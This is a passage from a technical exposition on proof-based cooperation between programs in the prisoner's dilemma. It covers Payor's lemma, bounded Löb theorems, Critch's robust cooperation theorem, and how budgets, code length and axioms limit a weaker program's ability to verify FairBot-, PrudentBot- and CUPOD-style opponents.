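4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation. The group is provably trustworthy.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

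To use the lemma, each designer writes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". Critch states the result for three programs, which may use different extensions of Peano Arithmetic. Critch estimates that the proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

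Payor also describes a two-player version, in which A cooperates if it can prove "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates". *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that, with unlimited searches, this rule is logically equivalent to FairBot's, so the two programs behave the same way. Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but conceded in a comment on a follow-up post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), that the core mechanism echoes it.

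The lemma does avoid one demanding step. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma's proof never has to go from □x ("x is provable") to □□x ("it is provable that x is provable"). In the bounded theorem, this is the verification in step 3, which required the degree-16 bound.

Payor's lemma may also be easier to extend to uncertain reasoning, according to *Comparing Payor & Löb*. Löb's theorem does not carry over well when "provable" is replaced with "probable". The theorem says that a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" must also prove φ, but a person can think a weather forecast very reliable and still not expect rain.

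### Payor's program with a limited budget

In the discussion below Critch's post, Payor proposed a program for limited budgets. It searches for longer and longer proofs, so that an easy decision remains easy for the opponent to verify. For each length i from 1 up to its budget k, program A looks for a proof of at most i symbols of this sentence:

"If A's cooperation with B has a proof of at most i + d symbols, then B cooperates with A."

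Here d is a fixed constant. A cooperates if it finds such a proof at any length. Once A has found an i-symbol proof, a few more symbols should be enough to prove that A cooperates, so A can assume that its own cooperation is provable while it examines B.

Payor claims without proof that two such programs cooperate if both budgets are large enough and defect otherwise, and that the program can also cooperate with FairBot. The FairBot case is easy to reconstruct. If B is FairBot with budget n, it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most n symbols that A cooperates. If i + d ≤ n, the sentence A is trying to prove follows directly from B's rule, so A can find a short proof of it without Löb's theorem. B then cooperates too, if the proof that A cooperates fits within B's budget.

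It is less clear that the program is unexploitable. Suppose A finds a proof of i symbols for the sentence in quotation marks and cooperates. If the proof system is sound, the sentence is true, but it guarantees B's cooperation only if A's cooperation has a proof of at most i + d symbols. The natural way to prove that A cooperates is to verify the i-symbol proof inside the system. The known general bounds on the length of this verification are e\*i symbols, which Critch and colleagues assume, and the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved. For large i, both exceed i + d. If every proof of A's cooperation is longer than i + d symbols, the sentence is true whatever B does, and B may defect.

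Replacing i + d with an allowance large enough for the full verification would close this gap, but B would then need a larger budget. In the same discussion, Critch suggested instead using a bounded form of the lemma that combines short, medium and long proofs, but had not yet worked out the precise lengths.

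## How large a gap in power the weaker party can bridge

Two FairBots with the same large budget cooperate, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. A weaker party usually faces a program with a larger budget, and often one that somebody else designed on different principles. Critch proved a theorem for this case that covers two different programs with budgets m and n, however far apart m and n are. But the theorem assumes that each program has a larger budget when its opponent's code is long, and a weak machine may not have the compute for this increase. If A's budget stays fixed, A can still cooperate with a FairBot B whose budget is exponentially larger. The length of B's code limits A much more tightly than the size of B's search does.

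### What each program has to guarantee

Critch's condition on the programs is called G-fairness. Let |X| be the length of program X's source code in symbols, and let G be an increasing function. A program Aₖ with budget k is G-fair if the proof system proves the following for every k and every opponent X:

If "X(Aₖ) = C" has a proof of at most k + G(|X|) symbols, then Aₖ(X) = C.

The term G(|X|) is an allowance on top of the basic budget. If G(ℓ) = ℓ², for example, an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code adds a million symbols to the budget. The allowance exists because the sentence "X cooperates with Aₖ" has to identify X, so proofs about long programs tend to be long.

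A FairBot that searches up to k + G(|X|) symbols is G-fair. Many other programs are too, because the condition only covers cases where a short enough proof exists. CooperateBot is trivially G-fair because it always cooperates. Critch and colleagues informally describe a G-fair program as one that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

This leaves the stronger party, B, free to run any other analysis its owner likes and to cooperate for other reasons, provided its code guarantees this one response and the guarantee has a proof. G-fairness does not protect B's owner, however, since CooperateBot is G-fair and cooperates even with agents that defect. A is safe because it is a FairBot, which cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

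### The robust cooperation theorem

The theorem reuses two functions from the bounded version of Löb's theorem. E(ℓ) is the cost of verifying an ℓ-symbol proof inside the proof system, and f is an increasing function such that f(k) outgrows E(c lg k) for every constant c. Suppose that G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) and that Aₖ and Bₖ are both G-fair. Then there is a number r such that, for all m > r and all n > r,

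Aₘ(Bₙ) = C and Bₙ(Aₘ) = C.

The two budgets vary independently, so m could be r + 1 while n has a million digits. The two programs may also have different source code and designers.

The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to a sentence about all large budgets at once. Let p(k) be the sentence "for all m > k and all n > k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other".

1. **Assume a short proof.** Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols.

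2. **Apply it to two particular budgets.** Since p(k) covers every m and n above k, writing two specific numbers into it gives a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ. The extra symbols mostly go on writing the two numbers, so the new proof has a length of about f(k) + c lg m + c lg n, or a small multiple of f(k) if parts of the original proof have to appear more than once.

3. **Check that it fits.** Against Bₙ, program Aₘ has a budget of m + G(|Bₙ|). The code of Bₙ contains the number n in binary, so |Bₙ| is at least lg n, and the allowance is therefore more than 6f(n). This covers both the multiple of f(k), because n is larger than k, and the c lg n symbols, because f outgrows any multiple of lg. The basic budget m covers c lg m. So the proof fits, and Aₘ cooperates. The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows that Bₙ cooperates.

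4. **Apply the bounded Löb theorem.** Steps 1 to 3 work inside the proof system for every large k. The system therefore proves "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is the theorem's first condition. It follows that the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, and any such k can serve as r.

B's budget, n, appears in two places in this argument. In step 3, B needs room for a proof that A cooperates, and a larger n makes that easier. In step 2, A's proof has to include n, which takes about lg n symbols each time. The proof doesn't trace B's search, so it doesn't matter to A how long that search would take. If B's owner raises n from 10¹² to 10²⁴, A's proof grows by 40 binary digits for each time n appears in it.

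The number r also depends on how the two programs are designed, because the proof relies on both being G-fair, which must also be proved in the system. For a FairBot, this takes a few lines about one search and one return statement. If B's code is tangled, the proof that B is G-fair may be very long, which would make r large too.

### The conditions in later versions

Critch published both theorems in a logic journal, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). According to Critch and colleagues, the journal version makes the same assumptions about the proof system as the preprint and doesn't require a linear verification cost.

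Critch and colleagues then restate the growth condition for a linear verification cost as f(k) exceeding c lg k for *some* positive constant c, which is too weak. For example, if f(k) is half of lg k and p(k) is a false sentence that contains the number k, such as "k = k + 1", then p(k) is longer than f(k) symbols and so has no proof of at most that length. The statement "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)" is therefore true, and the theorem would then imply that the false sentence p(k) has a proof. The condition has to hold for every positive c, as in the preprint. The error doesn't affect their own results, which only use f(k) = k and f(k) = k/2.

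The proof system must also be able to prove the growth condition, because step 3 takes place inside that system. *Math for AI safety* probably means this when it lists "internal domination" as something mathematicians still have to establish for a specific proof system. It also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument", which is a reason to trust the form of Critch's inequalities more than constants such as the 6.

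### What the allowance costs

The theorem sets no limit on the gap because A's budget isn't really fixed. How much it grows depends on the cost of verification.

Suppose first that this cost is linear, as Critch and colleagues assume. Then f(k) = (lg k)² grows fast enough, and the allowance must be slightly more than 6ℓ² for an opponent with ℓ symbols of code. For an opponent of 1,000 symbols, that is about six million symbols, which an ordinary computer can store.

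Duclaux and colleagues proved only that the cost is at most a polynomial of degree 16. With that bound, f(k) = (lg k)¹⁷ is suitable, and the allowance rises to more than 6ℓ¹⁷. For the same 1,000-symbol opponent, that is more than 6 × 10⁵¹ symbols, far more than any computer could hold. The true cost may be much lower than the proved bound, but a designer who wants a guarantee can't assume so.

A weaker party with a fixed machine therefore needs to know what happens without the allowance.

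### How far a fixed budget reaches

Let A be FairBotₘ and B be FairBotₙ, with m ≤ n and no allowance. For A to find the proof in step 2, the following must hold:

f(k) + c lg m + c lg n ≤ m.

This inequality fails when n is large enough. If n has more than m binary digits, A cannot write out the sentence it must prove, so its search fails and it defects. p(k) is then false for every k, because p(k) means that A cooperates with every FairBot that has a larger budget.

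A sentence that claims less avoids the problem. The result below is derived from Critch's inequality and is not a published theorem. Let q(k) be the sentence "FairBotₘ and FairBotₙ cooperate with each other whenever k < m ≤ n and c lg n ≤ k/4".

1. Suppose that q(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols.
2. For any m and n that satisfy the restriction, this gives proofs that A cooperates and that B cooperates, each with at most k/2 + c lg m + c lg n symbols. Here c is large enough to include the fixed overhead and the work of checking that m and n satisfy the restriction.
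3. The restriction keeps c lg n below k/4, and c lg m is below m/4 once m is large. Since k is less than m, the total is less than m. It is also less than n, so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.
4. The system can carry out this argument for every large k, so it proves "if q(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then q(k)". The function k/2 outgrows the cost of verification, whether that cost is linear or a polynomial of degree 16. By the bounded Löb theorem, q(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

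Setting k = m − 1 shows that, once m is above the threshold, FairBotₘ cooperates with every FairBotₙ for which n ≥ m and c lg n is at most about m/4. The largest such n is about 2^(m/4c), so the gap that A can bridge grows exponentially with its budget. Doubling m squares the largest n. The factor of one quarter is a margin chosen for convenience, and a finer division of the budget would let c lg n be almost as large as m.

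The result depends on how the proof length needed to handle a number grows with its number of digits. The derivation assumes that this length is proportional to the number of digits, which is plausible if the proof system allows abbreviations, because a proof can write n once and then refer to it by a short symbol. Duclaux and colleagues don't use abbreviations and count every symbol on every line, so a proof that works through a number digit by digit, repeating the whole number on each line, has a length of about the square of the number of digits. In a related calculation of theirs, a few extra lines that write out a budget k add a term of order (lg k)². The same derivation works with quadratic length, but c(lg n)² has to stay below m/4. The largest n falls from about 2^(m/4c) to about 2^√(m/4c), and A has to quadruple its budget to handle twice as many digits. The gap still grows faster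 than any fixed power of m.

### An example with a budget of 10,000 symbols

Suppose that A's budget m is 10,000 symbols. The table gives the number of symbols that a proof would spend on B's budget alone.

| B's budget n | Binary digits | Proof writes n 5 times | Proof writes n 20 times | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 40 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2^1,000 | about 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
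| 2^20,000 | about 20,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400 million |

A budget of 10¹² is a hundred million times A's, but writing it takes at most 16 per cent of A's budget in any of the three columns. A budget of 2^1,000 fits only if the proof mentions it no more than a few times. A budget of 2^20,000 doesn't fit, because writing it once takes twice as many symbols as A can search.

A shorter name for B's budget can remove this obstacle. B's source code could contain the seven-character expression "2^20000", and A's proof could use the expression without expanding it. If A has the budget k and B has the budget 2^(2k), written as a formula in k, a proof about the pair only has to write k. The bounded Löb theorem then applies directly, and the two programs cooperate for every sufficiently large k. With k = 10,000, B's budget is 2^20,000. Other formulas also work, as long as the proof system can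 prove that the result is always a number at least as large as k. Each formula has its own threshold for k, so this doesn't cover every possible n at once.

Budgets of this size are only of theoretical interest. If B could store one symbol on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, its budget would have about 266 binary digits, and writing that number 20 times would take 5,320 symbols. A therefore needs a few thousand extra symbols to make up the difference in budgets with any opponent that could physically exist, if the space needed to handle a number grows in proportion to its length. If the space grows with the square of the length, A needs some tens of thousands.

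Cooperation in this example may need more than 10,000 symbols, because the proof also has a part whose length doesn't depend on n, and m has to be above the unknown threshold of the bounded Löb theorem. The earlier illustration, where verification effort was linear, already needed more than a million symbols.

If A's budget is too small, A's owner has to raise it, because B's owner can't compensate by making B's search longer. If A finds no proof that B cooperates, A defects. No sound proof system can then prove that A cooperates, so a FairBot with any budget defects in return, and each player gets 1.

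*Math for AI safety* lists the missing threshold as an open problem. The question is how many symbols a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can require when the proof of its hypothesis has k symbols. According to the paper, a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much computation is enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that cooperation is possible. As a first step, the paper proposes running a bounded proof search for two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

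Critch and colleagues describe a more general version of the task. A computer program already works out who cooperates with whom when searches are unlimited, and they would like it to also report the proof length each search needs, so that a designer could look up the budget for a particular pair of programs. There isn't yet a machine-checked result for unequal budgets either, since the table of outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues verified in Lean gives both programs the same k.

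### The length of the opponent's code

A has to prove the sentence "B cooperates with A", which must identify both programs. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so if identifying B takes more than m symbols, A's search fails even if B would have cooperated.

Duclaux and colleagues identify a program by a number that encodes its text, and build an expression for that number from the program's parts. A budget inside the program appears in binary, so a large budget adds little to the expression's length, while a long program text normally adds its full length.

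An agent A with a proof budget of 10,000 symbols might face a FairBot with 500 symbols of code and a proof budget of 10¹². If A's code is also about 500 symbols long, the sentence A must prove takes a little over 1,000 symbols, which leaves almost 9,000 for the argument. If A instead faces a neural network with 10¹² stored parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine the network's output), the sentence is a hundred million times longer than A's budget, even at one symbol per parameter. A cannot write that sentence within its budget, even if the network decides in a second or would have cooperated with everyone.

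| | Short FairBot | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Length of B's code | 500 symbols | at least 10¹² symbols |
| B's proof budget | 10¹² | none |
| Can A state the claim in 10,000 symbols? | Yes | No |
| A's action | C, if the rest of the proof fits | D |

Critch's allowance grows with the opponent's code, so a G-fair program would in principle have enough room for the network. If verification effort grows linearly, however, the allowance for 10¹² symbols of code is more than 6 × 10²⁴ symbols, and a machine that could search proofs of that length would not be the weaker party.

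A short name for the network helps only if one exists. If a ten-line program had generated all the parameters, A could refer to the network as the output of that program, although A would still have to run it and compare the results to confirm this. Most long texts have no such description. Among all binary texts of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits, because there are too few shorter texts to give each one its own description. Trained parameters do contain regularities, so some compression may be possible, but fitting 10¹² parameters into 10,000 symbols would require extraordinary compression.

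A better approach for the stronger party is to keep the decision separate from the parameters. Suppose that B consists of a short rule followed by a huge data file, and that the rule doesn't use the file in this game. A's designer could then have A look for a proof that every program consisting of this rule and a data file of up to 10¹³ symbols cooperates with A. This statement quotes the rule but not the data. A then only has to check that B has the right form. A remains unexploitable, since anything true of all such programs is also true of B. B needs a budget large enough to refer to itself, data included, but it has the computing power for that. This approach doesn't help if the network itself makes the decision, because a proof would then have to take the parameters into account.

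Longer code may also raise the budget needed for the rest of the argument. *Math for AI safety* raises the question of whether the smallest budget at which two programs cooperate grows only polynomially with the length of their descriptions. A weaker party would want this growth to be polynomial and of low degree. Even then, the budget would have to grow at least as fast as the length of the code, because the argument has to name that code.

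### When the stronger party uses stronger axioms

B may also reason from axioms that prove more than A's. Let A be a FairBot that searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), and B a FairBot that searches in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves everything about the natural numbers that PA proves and more, including that PA is consistent.

It might seem that A would have to trust ZFC before it could predict what B will do. PA can't provide that trust. A PA proof that ZFC is consistent would also yield a PA proof of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But A needs much less. Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B" and b the sentence "B cooperates with A". With unlimited searches, PA can prove each of the first four lines:

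1. If PA proves b, then a. This is A's rule.
2. If ZFC proves a, then b. This is B's rule.
3. If PA proves a, then ZFC proves a. Set theory can define the natural numbers and prove PA's axioms about them, so there is a mechanical way to turn any PA proof into a ZFC proof.
4. If PA proves "a and b", then "a and b" is true. The first half follows from line 1, and the second from lines 3 and 2.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "a and b".

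A therefore finds a proof of b in PA, B finds a proof of a in ZFC, and both cooperate. Line 3 is the only line that relates the two sets of axioms. It requires PA to prove that ZFC proves whatever PA proves, which is a fact about how proofs can be rewritten, and it doesn't require any of ZFC's other theorems to be true.

This is a special case of the result by Barasz and colleagues on FairBots whose axioms share a common core, which here is PA itself. Their result also requires a proof, within the core, that both systems prove everything the core proves. Line 3 supplies this for ZFC.

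A's protection depends only on PA, even though B uses ZFC, because A cooperates only if PA proves that B cooperates. If ZFC turned out to prove a false statement about some program's behaviour, B might cooperate with a defector, and B's owner would bear the loss.

Converting the proof makes it longer, so when budgets are limited, the party that does the conversion needs a larger one. Suppose a ZFC version of a PA proof is up to 100 times as long. If A's budget is 10,000 symbols, B needs about a million for the converted proof, which is a small part of a budget of 10¹². If the players exchanged axioms, the weaker party would have to find the longer version and would need about 100 times the budget for the same argument. A weaker party therefore does best to search in the common core and leave the conversion to the stronger one.

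All of these results assume that B cooperates because it finds a proof. If B instead cooperates because one of its searches fails, A has to prove that no short proof exists, and it may be unable to prove this when B has a larger budget or stronger axioms.

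## Stronger programs whose cooperation the weaker party cannot prove

Suppose that B searches for a proof that A will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. A can verify B's cooperation only by proving that B's search fails, which requires A's budget to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of B's. A weaker program can verify a FairBot's cooperation across an almost exponential gap in budgets, because a FairBot cooperates when its search succeeds.

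### Why failure is harder to prove than success

A single proof is enough to show that a search succeeds, but showing that it fails requires ruling out every string within the length limit. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, point out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with that limit. Because the search is finite, checking every candidate always gives a proof of failure, but that proof is far longer than the limit. A shorter proof needs a general reason why no candidate works.

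Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof cannot always fit within the search's budget. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose the search succeeds. AntiBot then cooperates, so the proof it found has a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound system.
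2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols, because AntiBot would have found it.

When FairBot finds a proof of cooperation, it acts on the proof and makes its conclusion true, whereas AntiBot would make the conclusion false. A program with a larger budget can still prove that AntiBot defects.

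### From a failed search to a proof of consistency

AntiBot is contrived, but a related difficulty arises whenever one tries to prove that a search fails. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A contradiction implies every sentence, so a few extra lines turn a proof of a contradiction into a proof of any sentence φ. If the system could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than n symbols, a search for a proof of φ with a budget of n symbols would therefore succeed.

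Adding a few lines to a proof that the search fails thus turns it into a proof that the system has no contradiction of about n symbols. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, the added lines take on the order of (lg n)² symbols, and the length bound in the consistency statement is less than n by a multiple of lg n. Ignoring constants, these are about 1,600 and 40 for a budget of 10¹².

The reverse also holds when φ has a short refutation, as "DefectBot cooperates" does. Combining a proof of φ with the refutation would give a contradiction, so a proof of consistency up to slightly more than n symbols is nearly a proof that the search fails.

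By Gödel's second theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It can prove Con(n) for each particular n, but the proof may be long. Harvey Friedman found in 1979 that every proof of Con(n) within the system has at least n^ε symbols, for some positive constant ε that depends on the system, as reported in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016). The argument adapts Gödel's. Let δ(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols", which is what AntiBot's defection amounts to, and let E(n) again be the cost of verifying an n-symbol proof inside the system.

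1. Suppose δ(n) has a proof of at most n symbols. Verifying it inside the system takes E(n) symbols and proves that δ(n) has such a proof, which is exactly what δ(n) denies.
2. The two proofs together form a contradiction of about n + E(n) symbols.
3. Con(n + E(n)), with a small allowance for the extra lines, therefore implies δ(n), and the system can prove this implication briefly.
4. Every proof of δ(n) is longer than n symbols, so every proof of that consistency statement has nearly n symbols or more.

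The exponent ε therefore depends on how fast the work of verification grows. With the degree-16 bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved, these steps give an exponent of about 1/16, and with a linear bound they would give 1. Pudlák also reports a lower bound of order n/(lg n)² for systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object and reuse the name without restating its defining property.

Peano Arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory each prove their own Con(n) in a number of symbols polynomial in n, which gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof. A proof of n symbols can only contain formulas of limited complexity, and the system can define truth for formulas of that complexity. It then shows that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, so no such proof can end in a contradiction. This avoids listing the candidate proofs. For certain systems with finitely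 many axioms and the naming rule, the method needs only a linear number of symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether their system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

### What it costs a weaker party

Duclaux and colleagues give both programs the same budget. The consequence below for unequal budgets is an inference from their argument and Friedman's bound, not a published theorem.

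Let A be a FairBot with budget m, and suppose that B cooperates only if a search with budget n fails. If A finds a proof that B cooperates, adding a few lines that quote B's rule gives a proof that B's search fails. A few more lines give a proof of Con(k) for some k close to n. By Friedman's bound, A can therefore find a proof that B cooperates only if m is at least about n^ε.

The table shows how much the exponent matters. It ignores constants. The last row repeats the earlier estimate for a FairBot opponent, where n appears twenty times in A's proof.

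| Assumed minimum length | For n = 10¹² | For n = 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/16) | 6 | 32 |
| n^(1/2) | 1 million | 10¹² |
| n/(lg n)² | 600 million | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| FairBot opponent, for comparison | 800 | 1,600 |

An exponent of 1/16 would be no obstacle in practice, since a budget of 10,000 symbols would satisfy it for any n up to 10⁶⁴. But meeting a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a proof exists. The shortest general constructions Pudlák describes are linear in n, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to plan for a budget at least linear in n. The near-exponential gap is impossible for any positive ε, because doubling A's budget multiplies the largest possible n by at most a constant, whereas against a FairBot it squares the largest n.

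This difficulty depends on the agents' axioms. Suppose that A reasons in a system T, while B searches for proofs in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for B's system, and proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. But Freund and Pakhomov show that Peano Arithmetic does have polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for itself plus "slow consistency", an axiom that is weaker than full consistency but that Peano Arithmetic still cannot prove.

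If A has the stronger axioms instead, the difficulty largely disappears. Pudlák notes that when T proves the full consistency of a system S, T's proofs of Con(n) for S have only about lg n symbols, because T can substitute n into a general theorem. A weaker party that searches in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, could therefore give a short proof that B's search in Peano Arithmetic for an easily refuted sentence fails. The axiom adds no risk, since A's owner already relies on Peano Arithmetic being sound, and a sound system is consistent. A should search in the axioms the two programs share when it faces a FairBot, but here it needs an axiom that B's search lacks.

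### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It is designed to defect against CooperateBot, earning 3 where FairBot earns only 2. Barasz and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something worse but doesn't, so formally it plays CooperateBot, yet nobody infects their friends to repay it. They also prove that a program defined purely by what it can prove about behaviour cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot if it examines only how its opponent treats it, so it also needs a check involving a third program.

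FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so to pass that check, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this when the search is unlimited. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, while it still looks for a proof of its opponent's cooperation in Peano Arithmetic. This version is unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself. If it ran both checks in Peano Arithmetic, two copies would defect against each other.

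Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same budget k and the same axioms for both checks. Its results depend on whether the required proofs about failed searches fit within k. The table lists PrudentBot's action first, and its entries hold for large k.

| Opponent | If the proofs fit | If they don't fit |
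|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D |
| CIMCIC | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, C | D, D |
| CUPOD | D, D | D, C |

If the proofs don't fit, two PrudentBots get a payoff of 1 each, although each would reward a cooperator it could verify. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proofs don't fit, because nobody has shown that they do.

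With unequal budgets, it matters which party runs PrudentBot. If the weaker party, A, runs it and B runs FairBot, A has to prove that B's search against DefectBot fails, which takes at least n^ε symbols. If A runs FairBot and B runs PrudentBot, B has to prove that A's shorter search fails. That proof has length polynomial in m, so it may fit within B's budget. A only has to prove that B's checks succeed, and it can do so briefly if the proof system establishes once, for all m, that the polynomial-length proof exists. That this arrangement works is also an inference, but it suggests that the stronger program should be the one that includes a check on DefectBot.

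### CUPOD

CUPOD, or CupodBot, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit it when both have the same large budget, but they could not complete a proof. The two programs look the same except that C and D are exchanged, which suggests that they play opposite actions. This argument is incomplete because exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker.

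Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system in which the exchange works. The system has two constants for the actions and an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The result then follows in three steps.

1. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot. Exchanging C and D throughout, including in the programs, turns this sentence into "FairBot defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove.
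2. Each sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the other does, so both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CUPOD cooperates while CUPOD defected, which is impossible in a sound system. Both therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

FairBot's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets 0. This holds at every equal budget, including very small ones.

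A further inference from these results is that a large enough gap in budgets removes the exploitation. Let A be a FairBot and B a CUPOD whose budget has room for a proof that checks every candidate in A's search. A's budget is then too small to prove that B's search fails, so A defects. B can prove that A defects by checking A's candidates, so B defects too, and each player gets 1. Exchanging C and D in both programs makes A the CUPOD and B the FairBot, with B still having the much larger budget. Both then cooperate, because B can verify that A's search fails. The exhaustive check requires an astronomically large gap, though a cleverer proof might need a much smaller one. CUPOD is still a poor choice for a weaker party, because it gets 0 against a FairBot of equal budget.

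### The table of outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how twelve programs play against each other and against their own copies, a total of 78 pairings. They proved the outcomes of 69 in Lean, mostly for sufficiently large budgets. The other nine depend on proofs about failed searches, and showing that such a proof fits within the budget would answer the bounded consistency problem positively.

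Each of the nine includes either FairBot or CIMCIC, the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The failed search can be the prover's own. DBot, for example, runs its opponent against DefectBot and then plays the opposite action. It cooperates with FairBot because FairBot defects against DefectBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove, within its own budget, that its search against DefectBot fails. If it can't, it defects and DBot's owner gets 0.

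The same work answers several questions from Critch and colleagues, at least for this proof system.

| Question or example | Result |
|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| DIMCID against CooperateBot, given as mutual cooperation | Refuted: DIMCID defects |
| FairBot against DIMCID | Both defect |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Undecided between three outcomes |
| Whether a bounded PrudentBot exists | It does |

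DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against every program when its proof budget is large. The conditional is true whenever DIMCID defects, because "I cooperate" is then false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore extends to a proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, that proof exists at large budgets. DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although Critch and colleagues listed this game among their easy examples and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. FairBot can't prove the false claim that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects as well.

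When CUPOD plays CIMCIC, both cooperate if CIMCIC proves its conditional in time. If CIMCIC fails but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds its proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC exploits it. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the game to these three outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues identified which failed searches determine the outcome.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations made up of eight of the programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. The outcomes of two pairings among the eight depend on whether certain proofs fit, which has not been settled. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation when the proofs were assumed not to fit, and 959 did when they were assumed to fit. Whether the proofs fit therefore matters more to a designer facing one particular opponent than to these populations.

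### How to write a program that a weaker reader can verify

A stronger party that wants a weaker one to cooperate should make its own cooperation follow from a search that succeeds. Critch and colleagues similarly suggest that before two organisations open their records, each should adopt a policy of cooperating once it can establish that the other will cooperate. Otherwise, organisations that cooperated only because neither could predict the other's defection may start to defect.

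Ordinary computation is better than a proof search when it can settle the question. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot at every budget, but FairBot can verify this only by proving that the search fails. If CupodTrollBot instead compared its opponent's source code directly with CUPOD's, FairBot would only need to prove that the two differ at some position. CupodTrollBot would treat each opponent as it did before, apart from differences at tiny budgets, and its cooperation with FairBot would have a short proof.

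A condition that never changes a program's action can still make the program unverifiable. WaitFairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, is a FairBot that uses Peano Arithmetic with K added consistency axioms and cooperates only if this stronger system is consistent. The system is consistent, so the condition never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating, but an opponent has to prove the condition before it can predict cooperation. Barasz and colleagues report that every program in their proof-based family that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, even with unlimited searches.

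If B's owner insists on a search that has to fail, the owner can give that search a separate, smaller budget. B may use 10¹² symbols for its other work and only j symbols for this search. The consistency statement that A has to prove then grows with j, not with B's full budget.

When a design breaks these rules, neither program reports an error. Two PrudentBots that can't verify each other both return D, and their owners see the same result as if they had met DefectBot. Raising both budgets may not help, because proving that a longer search fails also takes a longer proof. Raising only A's budget can help, since the known proofs of consistency have length polynomial in B's budget, but a weaker party may lack the compute to do this. In that case, A can prove B's cooperation only if B's code is changed or A is given an additional axiom.

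## Finding the proof or receiving it from the stronger party

Even when there is a short proof that B cooperates, A may never find it, because FairBot tries strings one at a time and an alphabet of just 30 symbols gives about 10¹⁴⁸ strings of length 100. Checking a proof line by line takes far less computation, since the time is polynomial in the length of the proof. If B's owner supplied the proof, A would only have to check it.

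### Why searching costs more than checking

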